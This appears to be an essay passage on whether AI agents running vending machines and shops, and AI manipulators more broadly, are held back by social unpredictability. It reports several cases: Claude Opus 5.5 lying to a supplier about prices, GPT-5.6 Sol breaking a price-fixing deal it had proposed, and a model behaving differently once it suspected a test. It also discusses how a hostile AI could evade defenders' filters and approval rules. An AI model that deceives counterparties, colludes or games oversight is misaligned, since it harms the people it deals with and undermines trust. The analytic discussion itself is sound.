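AI agents have already pursued goals over many rounds of messages. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an agent that played the board game Diplomacy. In this game, seven players negotiate privately and then move at the same time. In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. On each turn it predicted the other players' moves from the board and their messages, chose its own move and negotiated to support it, then planned again after seeing the result. This strategy was adaptive and worked through messages, but everyone could see the board, the rules never changed and the games were short.

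*Vending-Bench* (2025) tested language models on a long task in which they had to stock, price and manage a simulated vending machine. Each step was simple, and in some runs the best models earned more than the human baseline, but performance often deteriorated over time. The Decoder describes the usual pattern, in which an agent wrongly believed that an order had arrived, then gave up or got stuck repeating itself. Agents that could keep more text in view failed in the same way. The agents had lost track of their current situation, so better long-range forecasts would not have prevented these failures.

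The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. As of September 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515. The leading models work at a steady rate all year and find good prices by bargaining persistently or changing suppliers. They can do both without predicting which supplier will fail.

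They still fall well short of good play. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much. In *MerchantBench*, which simulates a year of running an online shop, the best AI set-up finished with 27.3% of the average human participant's assets. Agents in that test learn about supply problems promptly but don't find out how an order turned out until later, so they have to connect the result with a decision made long before. A manipulator would also often get its feedback late.

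A capable model can also adapt badly because it misunderstands its situation. In November 2026 the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on a test of running a vending machine for a year. The model correctly suspected that it was being tested, and it treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

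An AI that talks to many people with their own aims gives each of them a chance to influence it, as trials of AI-run shops show. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, and employees persuaded the model to sell tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts. With newer models and better tools, Anthropic largely eliminated the loss-making weeks and opened shops in New York and London, but people could still manipulate the agent. In a separate trial, Wall Street Journal reporters talked a vending agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

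Agents have struggled with larger businesses as well. Luna, an AI that manages a shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, which is a loss of coherence. The trouble at a Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona is harder to classify, because a human manager might have failed there too. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the model equals or exceeds the takings.

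Where the cause is clear, most of these failures happened because the agent lost track of the situation or gave in to people who exploited it. Few, if any, came from events that no one could have foreseen. This is evidence against the idea that social unpredictability is what limits today's agents. It is weak evidence about whether unpredictability would stop a better agent, because running a shop rarely requires planning through a long chain of other people's reactions. Developers can also reduce incoherence and gullibility, and the best scores on Vending-Bench 2 have been rising by about $822 a month.

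### Rivals who adapt too

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version of the test, in which several agents operate vending machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for the three models running alone and competing against one another.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Against the other two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
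| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Some of the loss must come from sharing customers, but competitors also respond to one another's prices. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes an earlier contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Any agent that had based its plans for the year on the agreement would have had to revise them.

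A pattern that one side can exploit tends to disappear once the other side notices it. Suppose your opponent at rock, paper, scissors plays rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If you always play paper, you win half the rounds and lose a quarter. Once your opponent chooses all three equally often, paper wins only as often as it loses, and knowing their old habit no longer helps you.

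In one Vending-Bench run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. Deceptions like this work only while suppliers believe such claims. A real supplier who learned the truth might ask for invoices from then on, which would also slow honest bargaining.

People can also learn to resist persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its persuasive effect by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the study's 60 policy questions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) finds that a brief lesson also helps. Learning to compete with the AI is harder. Coached debaters could practise against the system that had beaten them and see what it would have said at each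 point in their old conversations, but their persuasive effect rose by a statistically insignificant 1 point.

When both sides learn, the result depends mainly on the difference in skill between them. Chess ratings express this directly. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points gives a player an expected score of 76%. If both players become 500 points stronger, each sees much further ahead, but the expected score is still 76% because it depends only on the gap between them. It therefore matters a great deal whether people facing a hostile AI would have AI tools as good as its own.

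As with the urns, the outcome also depends heavily on whether the stronger side has to win every time. A side with a 76% chance of winning each of nine independent rounds wins most of them 96% of the time, but wins all nine only 8% of the time. An AI competing for market share can therefore lose many customers and still come out ahead, while an AI carrying out a secret plot could be stopped by a single alert person.

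### The defenders' view

Unpredictability also hampers people trying to stop a manipulator. They can't work out the plan in advance if the manipulator hasn't settled on one. The CIA had far more information than the crowds in Iran but still misjudged the Shah's position. O'Rourke's finding that most covert operations were exposed is only partly reassuring, because exposure after a coup doesn't restore the old government.

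Defenders also have to find a few hostile messages among many innocent ones. Suppose an organisation receives a million requests a year, of which 100 are part of an attempt to manipulate it. A filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 99 correct warnings and 9,999 false ones. Staff who investigated every warning would find about 99 in 100 to be false, and they might stop looking carefully. Making the filter more sensitive would probably produce more false warnings.

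Corrections can reverse a false belief, as Costello and colleagues found, but someone first has to know which belief to correct. Countermeasures may also have unforeseen side effects. For example, if a ministry tried to keep out an AI by no longer accepting advice by email, it could lose the warnings of honest experts.

But defenders can choose measures that do not depend on a forecast. A rule that two people must approve every payment above £10,000 works against plots the defenders have not foreseen. A manipulator who learns of the rule can ask for many payments of £9,000 instead, which the defenders will catch only if they keep watching how people respond to the rule.
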